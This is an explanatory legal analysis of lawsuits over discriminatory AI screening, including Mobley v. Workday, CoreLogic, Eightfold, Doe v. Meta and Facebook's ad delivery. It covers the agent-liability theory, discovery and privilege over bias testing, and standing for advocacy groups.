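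She also asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a supplier knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers using it do not know this. The employers would have no discriminatory intent, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the supplier was liable as an agent. The example is a good argument for agent liability in cases of intentional discrimination, but it gives less support to the disparate impact claims that survived. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing how the tool works, even if the supplier is not liable. The wording of the statutes is the stronger argument for supplier liability on those claims.

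Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but under Ninth Circuit precedent knowledge is not enough to show intent. He may ask to restore those claims if the evidence reveals intent. His disparate impact claims survived because rejections from so many employers in different industries made it plausible that a common component was responsible.

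### The age collective

On May 16, 2025, Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants. Age cases use collective actions, in which each person must choose to join and the plaintiff must show that the members are "similarly situated." Workday argued that they were not, because they had applied for different jobs at different companies, and each company could switch the AI features on or off.

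Lin's answer, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), was that Mobley had alleged a "unified policy," namely the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Whether that system has a disparate impact on people over 40 is one question with one answer for everybody. She limited the collective to applicants aged 40 and over, since September 24, 2020, who meet three conditions:

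1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or the system rejected the applicant automatically.

Members seeking a court order to stop the practice do not need to show that they were qualified, because their injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could matter later if someone wants damages. Lin wrote that the tool's effects can differ among employers as long as statistics can prove a net disparity.

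Proving a net disparity will take more than adding up all the applications. Suppose one employer accepts 50% of applicants of any age and another accepts 10%. If 80% of older applicants apply to the second and 80% of younger ones apply to the first, the combined acceptance rates are 18% for older applicants and 42% for younger ones, a ratio of 0.43, even though neither employer treats the two groups differently. The plaintiffs' expert will have to compare people who applied for similar jobs at the same employer and then combine the results.

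The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine believed this was the first collective of its kind over AI in hiring, but noted that the legal standard at this stage is low. The immediate effect was only that other applicants would receive notice of the suit. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period and that hundreds of millions of people might try to join. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it occurred, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. By November 2026, just over 15,000 people had joined.

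### Can job applicants bring age-based impact claims?

Whether those 15,000 people have a claim depends on a difference in wording between Title VII and the ADEA. Title VII forbids practices that limit the opportunities of employees or "applicants for employment." The matching part of the ADEA refers to an employer's "employees," though it also protects "any individual" from losing employment opportunities. The full benches of two federal appeals courts, the Eleventh Circuit in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and the Seventh in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), concluded that applicants cannot bring impact claims under the ADEA.

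Lin reached the opposite conclusion in a footnote in 2024 and again, after full argument, on March 6, 2026. Workday pointed out that Congress had considered adding applicants to the provision but had not done so. According to HR Dive (2026), Lin answered that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. Workday also relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the rule that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. But the 2017 California decision that Lin followed did not depend on deference, and she found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive on its merits.

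Two full appeals courts have decided the underlying question for employers, so it is closer than the employment lawyer Heather Bussing allows in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Bussing calls Workday's arguments sketchy and suspects a strategy of delay, which may be true of the arguments about Congress and *Loper Bright*. Workday asked for permission to appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. Lin refused, in a decision that Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists under July 6, 2026, because an appeal in the middle of the case would not advance the case. The Ninth Circuit could therefore still undo the age claim after years of work.

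### California law and the disability claim

By then the plaintiffs had added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, though some of them live outside the state. Lin dismissed these claims in March 2026 because nothing tied them to California. The plaintiffs then revised them to allege that Workday designs, trains and runs its tools at its California headquarters, and on June 22 she let the revised claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she reasoned that applying California law to conduct inside California is not extraterritorial, wherever the rejected applicant lives. An older applicant in Chicago, whose federal impact claim the Seventh Circuit would reject, may therefore have a claim under California law against a developer based in California.

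State law also lets the plaintiffs pursue Workday without first proving a case against any employer. In 2024, Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination by its customers, because he had not named an employer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew of it. In 2026, Workday argued that its liability as an agent must likewise depend on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, citing *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities.

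The same ruling revived Jill Hughes's disability claim. Hughes, who has asthma and survived cancer, had lost in March because the complaint did not explain how the software could disadvantage people with physical disabilities. The new complaint alleged that the software can use proxies such as medical leave and employment gaps that match periods of treatment, and Lin found this specific enough. She struck another plaintiff's new race claim, and a theory that Workday was liable for screening its own job applicants, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them.

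### The fight over class certification

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. A class action normally includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. Before certifying one, the court examines the evidence much more closely than it did in 2025. On November 10, Workday filed its opposition and moved to break up the age collective.

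Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday argues that the suit combines three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. One compares résumés with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the opening, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people in the age collective. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

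Those statements about the expert, if accurate, are a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because the age claim needs evidence that the software causes a disparity by age. The plaintiffs do not have Workday's own bias tests, which the court held to be privileged. Workday also makes a weaker point, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. Since most applications fail at any employer, that comparison is weak evidence of whether the features make the odds worse for some groups than for others.

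Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She will also have to be satisfied with the plaintiffs' lawyers. In January 2026, Law360 reports, she said they had been "asleep at the wheel."

### How far the agent theory reaches

Lin's test is whether an employer has delegated a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, regardless of how the supplier performs it. She took this from cases about human agents, including a 1982 case in which a retirement plan's administrator was liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Her two main rulings sort the common cases as follows.

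| What the software does | Is its supplier an agent? | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A spreadsheet sorts applicants by birth date so that the employer can exclude older ones | No | Lin's example, 2024 |
| An email service delivers rejections | No | Lin's example, 2024 |
| A hiring platform applies criteria that the employer alone selected | No | 2025 order |
| A model scores applicants and shows the result to the employer | Yes, if it takes part in the decision | 2025 order |
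| A model rejects applicants automatically | Yes | 2024 order |
| A general-purpose language model ranks résumés at an employer's request | Open | Neither order |

Workday says its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. Lin did not think a tool must be able to reject people by itself. Candidate Skills Match, which compares résumés with a posting, labels applicants as a "strong," "good," "fair" or "low" match. She wrote that an applicant labeled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. This is sensible, because a recruiter with 800 applications may never read the ones at the bottom of the list. But the plaintiffs will eventually need evidence of what recruiters did with the labels, because the software did not cause the rejections if most recruiters ignored them.

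The theory also fits awkwardly with ordinary agency law, in which an agent acts on someone's behalf and under that person's control. But Lin used the customers' lack of tight control over Workday as a reason to hold the company separately liable. The two can be reconciled. A lawyer is a client's agent and still exercises independent judgment, and an employer that can configure a tool or switch it off has some control over it. An appeals court might still want better evidence of agency than a software subscription.

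Developers may respond by leaving more of the settings to their customers. If the insurer chooses every criterion, the developer resembles the spreadsheet company, even if the developer's sales staff recommended the criteria. Courts could limit this tactic by asking who actually determined the result. An insurer that chooses from a menu of options has little control if the developer's model still determines what counts as a good match.

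Suppliers of general-purpose models are probably less likely to be liable. If a recruiter pastes 200 résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best ten, the model evaluates the candidates, which a spreadsheet does not do, so Lin's focus on function would favor treating the model's supplier as an agent. But the supplier never agreed to screen anyone for this employer and may not know about the screening. A company that builds a hiring product on the model and sells it to employers has agreed to screen applicants, which makes it the more natural defendant. The model's supplier would be more likely to be liable if it marketed the model for screening applicants or helped the employer set up the process.

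### When the landlord sets the criteria

*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* raised a similar question about housing, and the software's developer, CoreLogic, won at trial. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked her landlord to let her son Mikhail move in with her. An accident the year before had left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. The landlord used CoreLogic's screening product, CrimSAFE, and turned him down after it reported a disqualifying criminal record. The record was a shoplifting charge from before the accident, and prosecutors had since dropped it. The property's staff saw that a record existed but not what it was.

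Arroyo and a fair housing group sued CoreLogic, arguing among other things that the product had a disparate impact on Black and Latino applicants. In 2019 the federal trial court refused to dismiss the case, partly because CoreLogic had advertised its expertise in judging criminal records and complying with housing law. After a trial, the same court ruled in 2023 that CoreLogic was not liable under the Fair Housing Act. The landlord had chosen which kinds of offenses to count, how far back to look, and what to do with the result. CoreLogic lost only on a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, over Arroyo's attempts to obtain her son's file.

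The plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit. Their case rested on the Act's ban on making a home "otherwise" unavailable, the phrase the Supreme Court relied on in *Inclusive Communities*. That phrase does not require the defendant to be a landlord or to make the final decision.

A rejection like Mikhail Arroyo's involves at least three choices: which offenses disqualify an applicant, how to sort the records into those categories, and how to act on the result. The landlord made the first and last choices, and CoreLogic did the sorting. The trial court's view is reasonable when the landlord's policy causes the harm, for instance by counting charges that never led to a conviction. It is less convincing when the sorting causes the harm, such as when the software puts a minor offense in a serious category, because the landlord did not choose that and may be unable to see it.

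The ruling is also closer to *Mobley* than the outcomes suggest. Judge Lin would also exclude from liability a supplier that only applies an employer's criteria. The claim is stronger against a developer that decides what makes a good tenant. In 2023, a Massachusetts judge let such a case proceed against SafeRent, which scored renters using its own system.

### Who pays when both are liable

An employer is liable for using a discriminatory test even if it bought the test from another company. The rejected applicant could therefore sue the insurer, the software company or both, though she could collect her lost wages only once. Mobley sued only Workday, which spared him from bringing more than 100 separate cases.

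If the insurer pays the whole judgment, it cannot use Title VII to make the developer share the cost. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an airline that had underpaid women could not recover part of what it owed from the unions that had agreed to the wages. How the insurer and the developer split the cost therefore depends largely on their contract. Software contracts often make the customer responsible for complying with employment law and cap what the developer owes the customer. Some contain an indemnity clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses.

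Courts disagree about whether such promises are enforceable in civil rights cases. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the Fourth Circuit refused to let the owner of apartment buildings that were inaccessible to disabled people recover its costs from the architect. The court reasoned that an owner that could pass on the entire cost would have less reason to obey the law. The Ninth Circuit allowed a similar claim in *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services* (2017), reasoning that contractors are often best placed to prevent the violation and should pay for their own mistakes. Both arguments apply to AI systems. A developer has little reason to test its model if thousands of customers have promised to cover its liability, and an employer has little reason to check what it is buying if the developer has promised to cover all of the employer's liability. Colorado has adopted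 its own rule on indemnity for AI systems.

None of these clauses binds the applicant, who signed neither contract. A developer can limit what it owes the insurer to a year's subscription fees, but that limit does not apply to an applicant who sues the developer directly. This gives the agent theory much of its financial importance. An employer sued alone must show that the score is job related, but the developer usually holds the evidence. If the employer's contract gives it no access to the validation studies, it may be unable to defend the model.

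## Getting evidence about how the system worked

An applicant rejected by an insurer may not know that software scored her, whereas the insurer knows which product it leased, even if it cannot get validation studies from the supplier. American courts address this imbalance through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. But she will get little from discovery unless her complaint is detailed enough to survive a motion to dismiss, so she first has to find out what she can without access to the insurer's records.

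### What a complaint must contain

A complaint must allege facts that make discrimination a plausible explanation, but it does not have to prove them. A disparate impact complaint must also identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. Judge Lin dismissed Derek Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024 partly because it did not identify one.

In July 2024, Lin let the disparate impact claims in Mobley's second complaint proceed because of the number and timing of his rejections and his allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data. Mobley had no internal documents from the company, but he had applied to many employers that used Workday's platform. Someone with a single rejection could not show a pattern like that.

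### Testing from outside

People can get better evidence before suing by submitting matched applications, which differ only in a trait such as age. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, alleging that its software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to the EEOC's complaint, a rejected applicant applied again with a later birth date and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview.

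A single pair was revealing there because the alleged rule was so simple. A model that weighs hundreds of features requires many pairs. Suppose testers, people who pose as applicants to check for discrimination, send 200 pairs of résumés that differ only in whether the name is more common among white or Black Americans. In 160 pairs, both résumés get the same result. In 30 pairs only the white-sounding name advances (b), and in 10 only the Black-sounding name does (c). If names made no difference, those 40 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

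z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (30 − 10) / √40 ≈ 3.2

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven fewer than three times in 1,000.

Chien and colleagues list such audit studies among the methods plaintiffs use against algorithms, but these studies detect only the effects of what the testers vary. If a model lowers scores for certain zip codes and colleges, two résumés with the same address and college will get the same score, and the test will miss the disparity. Companies also usually forbid fake applications in their terms of service. A federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that breaking a website's terms to study discrimination is not a crime under the main federal hacking statute, but the company can still close the testers' accounts.

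### Using credit-reporting law to see the score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 could give applicants some information without requiring them to bring a discrimination claim. It covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people and sell reports about them for decisions such as hiring. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before getting a report, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She can also ask the reporting company for her file and dispute errors.

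Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to apply these duties to AI scores. On January 20, 2026, they sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, in a California state court. They allege that the company combines data from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells tools for ranking candidates (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). The suit concerns scores from 0 to 5 for an applicant's "likelihood of success" (Epstein Becker Green, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*) and labels such as "team player" and "introvert" (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). Kistler told the New York Times, "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me" (quoted in LegalReader, *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes*, 2026).

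Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March and in April asked the judge to dismiss it, the latest step reported. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it makes software that employers use internally to analyze information applicants provide. This argument is fairly strong if the software reads only the résumé an applicant sent to that employer, but much weaker if Eightfold adds information it collected elsewhere, because background-check companies also compile outside information about people for employers.

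If the plaintiffs win, an applicant could learn that a score existed, who produced it and what information it used. That might be enough to write a plausible complaint. But she would not see other applicants' scores, so she could not calculate an adverse impact ratio without discovery.

### The Workday discovery ruling

Federal rules let each side demand any material that is relevant, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. Courts judging proportionality consider which side has better access to the information, a factor that favors people suing a developer. Mobley's lawyers asked Workday for its bias audits, data on applicants, and documents about how it built its tools and how customers use them.

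The plaintiffs' lawyers then let months pass. In *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin noted that they had never filed the arguments a magistrate judge had requested about the bias tests. Three months after receiving a list of Workday's customers, they had subpoenaed none of them, and they had apparently not opened whole volumes of Workday's documents.

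The plaintiffs renewed their requests in April 2026. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles discovery disputes in the case, ruled on May 29. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report these results:

| What the plaintiffs wanted | Did Beeler order it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workday's bias-testing data, code and results | No | Attorney-client privilege |
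| Applicant data belonging to Workday's customers | No | Workday does not legally control it |
| Workday's own workforce reports and federal contractor records | Yes | Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers |
| Names of applicants | No, the request was moot | The plaintiffs had said elsewhere that they did not need names |

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that test data are facts and that code is engineering work. Beeler replied that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, so handing over the data could reveal the lawyers' reasoning. She also relied on Workday's statements that the tests served to inform legal advice and that it had not submitted the data to a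 regulator.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege, in part by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet." Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough to waive the privilege. Judge Lin upheld the privilege ruling on June 24, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, an account of the dispute by the law firm Houston Harbaugh.

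Beeler's reasoning applies better to the lawyers' choice of data than to the results, because a table of selection rates reveals little about how a lawyer thinks. The best argument for protecting the results is that Workday produced them so its lawyers could advise it, much as an employee might write a confidential report for the company's lawyer.

The privilege does not cover ordinary applicant records, so the plaintiffs' expert could in principle use them to run a new test. But those records belong to the employers under Workday's contracts, and Beeler held that Workday had no right to obtain them on demand. The plaintiffs therefore have to subpoena employers one by one, and some employers told them to ask Workday. Beeler urged the parties to work this out together.

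The documents Beeler did order are a limited substitute. The main workforce report, the EEO-1, counts a company's employees by job category, race and sex. It does not count rejected applicants or give ages, so it cannot show how Workday's tools affected applicants over 40. She considered the records relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities.

### Testing through lawyers

Law firms soon began giving advice based on the ruling. Houston Harbaugh recommends that lawyers choose the data and comparisons for the tests from the start, and keep these tests separate from any that a regulator requires. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts the ruling with a New York copyright case against OpenAI, where the court ordered disclosure of a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs because lawyers had played little or no part in creating it. Sending a lawyer a copy of the results is therefore unlikely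 to protect them from disclosure.

Legal privilege gives companies a reason to route their bias testing through lawyers. This has some benefit for applicants, because a company that expects its tests to become evidence against it may decide not to test at all. But a company with privileged tests can discover a large disparity, leave the model unchanged and keep the figures from the people the model harms.

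Workday kept the privilege partly because it had not used the tests to argue in court that its tools are unbiased. If it does, it will probably have to produce the data. That risk matters little at the first step of a disparate impact case, where the plaintiff has to prove the disparity and the defendant can stay silent. At the second step, an employer that wants to prove business necessity with a validation study has to disclose the study. The privilege therefore most hurts plaintiffs who cannot measure the disparity themselves, or who need to prove that the company knew of a less discriminatory alternative.

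### Trade secrets and protective orders

Developers also object that their models are trade secrets. This objection is weaker, because a judge can order a company to disclose a trade secret under a protective order, which limits who may see it and for what purpose. The order might allow only outside lawyers and experts who do not work for competitors to examine the model, and only on a computer without an internet connection.

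Mobley's case had a small dispute of this kind in August 2025, when Workday objected to revealing which customers had enabled its AI features, saying that this could harm its competitive position. HR Dive reports that Lin agreed disclosing the general customer list could be harmful and told Workday to give a list of employers to an administrator instead. By October the plaintiffs' lawyers had a customer list too, so the objection only delayed disclosure.

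A plaintiff often does not need the most sensitive material. Applicants' scores, outcomes and group membership are enough to measure a disparity. Access to the model matters when she has to find the component responsible or show that a better version was possible. Developers rightly warn that a leaked model could help competitors and that applicants who know the scoring rules could exploit them, but these risks justify limiting access more than refusing to disclose.

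If the plaintiff's expert finds a serious flaw, a protective order may prevent the expert from warning applicants at other companies, whose lawyers must then request the same evidence again. Before a lawsuit, there is usually no judge to issue such an order, so a company can refuse to answer an applicant's questions by citing trade secrecy.

### Doe v. Meta Platforms

*Doe v. Meta Platforms* shows how little workers can prove when their employer holds all the records. In spring 2026, Meta announced it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its workforce. Twenty-six of them sued anonymously in federal court in California on July 13. It appears to be the first case against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs, according to Carrier Management (2026).

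All 26 plaintiffs had taken protected leave and had requested or received a disability accommodation, according to *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). Eight were women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four were men who had taken parental leave. Another plaintiff said a manager had warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for the layoffs.

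The complaint alleged that Meta used several internal systems to help choose which employees to dismiss. Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is...*, describes Metamate, an assistant built on a large language model; a "second brain" that employees had trained and that tracked their messages and documents; and a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. Meta also allegedly tracked how much each employee used AI tools. Someone on leave produces no keystrokes and uses no AI tools, so these measures would record the absence as poor performance.

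The workers sued under disability, pregnancy and family leave laws, among others. They also brought a disparate impact claim under Title VII, arguing that the scores harmed women more because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. Meta replied that people, not AI, had made all the decisions, and denied using employees' AI usage to identify whom to lay off.

That reply does not fully answer the impact claim. If managers chose from a list ranked by productivity score, the score was part of the selection process even though people made the final decision. But the plaintiffs would have to show that managers used such a list, and the proof would be in Meta's instructions to managers, the lists themselves, and records of who opened the scores.

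To show a disparity, the plaintiffs need the layoff rates for employees who did and did not take leave, and for their Title VII claim, the rates for women and men. The number of plaintiffs is not evidence of a disparity, because even a random layoff would include some people who had taken leave. For example, if 5% of Meta's employees had recently taken leave and Meta had chosen the 8,000 employees to lay off at random, about 400 of them would have taken leave.

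The workers asked Judge William Orrick for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that would have stopped Meta from completing the layoffs. He refused on July 17. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that he saw "serious questions" about the merits but no proof yet of irreparable harm, since money or similar relief could later make up for lost insurance, leave and stock. Orrick thought immigration status was different, because four of the workers had visas that Meta sponsored and would have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. He ordered Meta to file a sworn declaration explaining how and why it had selected those four.

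Orrick believed he had to accept Meta's account of the AI because the workers had no evidence to rebut it. "They were not in the rooms where it happened," he wrote. The workers' lawyers publicly asked current and former employees to come forward with information.

The workers also wanted a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would have preserved their jobs while they pursued their claims. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that Orrick said at a hearing on August 24 that they would probably not get one. He did not think the record showed they were likely to succeed, and he thought an arbitrator would be better placed to consider their request for an independent audit of the layoffs.

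### Why arbitration hides the evidence

Orrick could consider only temporary relief because the workers had agreed to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury. Wiessner reports that most American workers have signed such agreements. Meta's agreement has a narrow exception for urgent court orders, but each worker has to pursue the underlying claims individually and confidentially.

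Individual arbitration suits a dispute about one manager's decision better than a claim about a scoring system used on thousands of people. Evidence of disparate impact concerns the whole group, so each of the 26 workers may have to ask a different arbitrator for the same company-wide data. One arbitrator might order Meta to produce it and another might refuse. The lawyer Christine Webber, who is not involved in the case, told Wiessner that even a worker who proves that a system discriminates has no way to share this with colleagues.

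Mobley avoided the problem because Workday has no arbitration agreements with its customers' job applicants. A government agency can avoid it too, because the Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an employee's arbitration agreement does not stop the EEOC from suing and seeking relief for that employee. But the EEOC no longer pursues impact claims, so this route is of little use for them.

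### What investigators are missing

Chien and colleagues found that even agencies that can demand records have trouble getting complete ones. They searched the databases Westlaw and Lexis in May 2025 for legal actions over algorithmic discrimination and got 88 results, including duplicates. They discarded those in which the algorithm or the discrimination was incidental, then searched more widely for trial court cases and agency records that the databases miss. They ended up with 15 actions, including lawsuits, government enforcement and complaints to regulators. Several had settled and others were still pending.

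In at least one of the 15, access to the evidence cleared the company. New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card gave women worse credit terms. The bank behind the card could identify the factors in each complainant's case, such as income and missed payments. A regression analysis, which compares applicants while accounting for such factors, showed no unlawful disparity.

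From the 15 actions, Chien and colleagues derive five problems for machine learning researchers to work on: finding equally accurate but less discriminatory models, tracing bias through chains of algorithms, quantifying disparate impact, investigating with incomplete information, and estimating group membership when nobody recorded it. They write that investigators often get partial or inconsistent records from companies, which either documented their systems poorly or are withholding something. Most academic methods for measuring bias assume access to all the training data. Chien and colleagues want methods that can reconstruct an old version of a model from code fragments and logs, or test a system using only its inputs and outputs. Reconstruction would help in hiring cases, because a developer may have replaced the model that rejected an applicant long before her lawyers can inspect it.

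Chien and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete. It also probably understates the information problem, because it includes only cases where someone already knew enough to complain.

Mortgage applicants have better access to evidence than job applicants. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report data on their applications, including applicants' race, and much of the data is public. Researchers at the federal credit union regulator used data from 2020 and 2021 to study racial disparities in lending. When applicants sued Navy Federal Credit Union for race discrimination in 2023, they could cite that research in their complaint, before discovery began. No federal law requires employers to publish comparable data about the people they reject.

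## How advocacy organizations have won changes to AI systems

Advocacy organizations can sometimes find out how an employer's software treated other job applicants, which a rejected applicant cannot look up. Fair housing groups, civil rights lawyers and academic researchers can test a system hundreds of times, look for people it has harmed, and pay for a lawsuit that none of those people could afford alone. They have won changes to two widely used systems this way, Facebook's advertising and SafeRent's scores for renters. Both changes came from settlements, so no court decided whether either system was unlawful.

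### From a test to a settlement

Advocacy work usually starts with evidence gathered from outside the company. Some groups use testers, as Open Communities in Illinois did with a leasing chatbot. Researchers who study advertising buy ads themselves, because Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw each ad.

An advocacy organization can take its evidence to an agency with the power to demand records. In 2024, as Chien and colleagues note, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) urged the Federal Trade Commission to act against hiring software sold by Aon. The ACLU later filed a complaint over a HireVue interview tool. Such complaints cost little to file, but the agency may do nothing.

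Lawsuits are expensive, so lawyers choose test cases carefully. They want a plaintiff whose story makes the software's flaw obvious, such as a tenant it rated a poor risk despite good references and a government rent subsidy.

Organizations can also influence other people's cases through amicus briefs, in which a non-party offers the judge arguments. In February 2026 the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a large membership group for older Americans, asked to file one in *Mobley v. Workday*. According to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026), the foundation argued that the age discrimination law protects "any individual," including job applicants. Judge Lin ruled for the applicants three weeks later, but she had already taken that view in 2024, so the brief may have made little difference.

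Companies that fail to get a case dismissed often settle. A settlement can include terms that few judges would devise themselves, such as a new algorithm with numerical targets. But someone has to check that the company complies, which is hard unless the settlement gives an outsider access to the data.

### Can an organization sue in its own name?

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Fair housing groups long relied on *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) to establish standing. A Virginia apartment company told a Black tester that it had no vacancies but told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court let the Black tester sue even though she never meant to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available homes. It also let the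 group that employed her sue, because the company's racial steering had impaired the group's housing counseling.

Many lower courts then allowed groups to sue because they had spent money responding to discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a challenge to an abortion drug. It held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to study and campaign against something it opposes. The Court left room for groups whose existing services the defendant directly impairs, so The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Standing Analysis in FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, a law professor's commentary, goes too far in describing the Court as abandoning *Havens*.

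One group has already lost its case against a screening company because of the change. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center, which sued CoreLogic alongside Carmen Arroyo in 2018, had written guidance on criminal records and revised its training in response to the company's policies. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that this spending was not an injury and ordered the center's claim dismissed. The center had brought the claim on behalf of Black applicants. The Arroyos are not Black, so the dismissal ended that claim after a ten-day trial and almost eight years of litigation.

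The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, was strict about when organizations can sue even before 2024. Justia's *LA Fair Housing Action v. Azalea Garden* (2023) summarizes its ruling against a Louisiana group that had shifted effort from projects such as its annual conference to counteracting a landlord's alleged discrimination, but had not explained how this harmed its mission. 600 Camp's *Organizational Injury Standing* describes a later ruling in which the court turned away two legal-services nonprofits challenging a Texas immigration law.

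These rulings mostly do not affect individuals. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee declined to apply the new limits to a person suing under the Fair Housing Act. An organization can therefore find an injured renter and represent her, or sue alongside her. It can also sue in state or local court, where the federal limits on standing do not apply.

An organization that counsels clients still has a reasonable argument in federal court. In one year, the Community Action Agency of Somerville, a plaintiff in the SafeRent case, worked with 29 renters who held housing vouchers, about 36% of its housing caseload. Whenever a landlord rejected one of these renters over credit screening, the agency's staff had to help find another apartment. Judge Angel Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, accepted this as an injury. The agency's work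 is more like the counseling in *Havens* than the Connecticut center's guidance and training are, though a strict court might reply that the agency helps clients find apartments anyway.

Groups also need money to run tests, and many get it from HUD. In August 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts vacated HUD's new rules for these grants and ordered the department to distribute the money under the previous year's structure, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA and Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. U.S. Department of Housing* (2026).

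### Facebook's targeting options

In October 2016, reporters at the news organization ProPublica bought a Facebook ad aimed at house hunters. They excluded users to whom Facebook had assigned an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "affinity," and Facebook approved the ad. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a federation of local groups, ran its own tests using a fictitious real estate company. The alliance and three local groups sued Facebook in New York in March 2018.

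In March 2019, Facebook settled with these groups and with the ACLU, a labor union and others who had brought related cases over job and credit ads. It paid just under $5 million in total. It also created a separate system for housing, job and credit ads, where advertisers could no longer target people by age, sex or zip code. It promised a page where anyone could search its housing ads.

This removed choices that advertisers had made, but Facebook still decided which of the eligible users saw each ad. Ads compete in an automated auction every time a user opens the site. The result depends partly on the advertiser's bid and partly on Facebook's prediction of whether the user will respond. If men have clicked on similar ads more often than women, the system tends to show the ad to men even when the advertiser wants to reach everyone.

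*Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), by Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, measured how Facebook's delivery of job ads skewed by gender and race. The researchers bought ads with the same target audience but different text and pictures. Facebook delivered ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female and the audience for taxi job ads was about 75% Black. The researchers also made some pictures almost transparent, so users saw a blank space but software could still read the image. The skew remained, which means Facebook's automated analysis of the picture, not only users' reactions to it, affected who saw the ad.

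In a 2021 study, after the settlement, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested whether differences in qualifications between groups could explain the skew in who sees job ads. They advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more are women. The jobs need similar qualifications, yet Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad. They found no such skew on LinkedIn.

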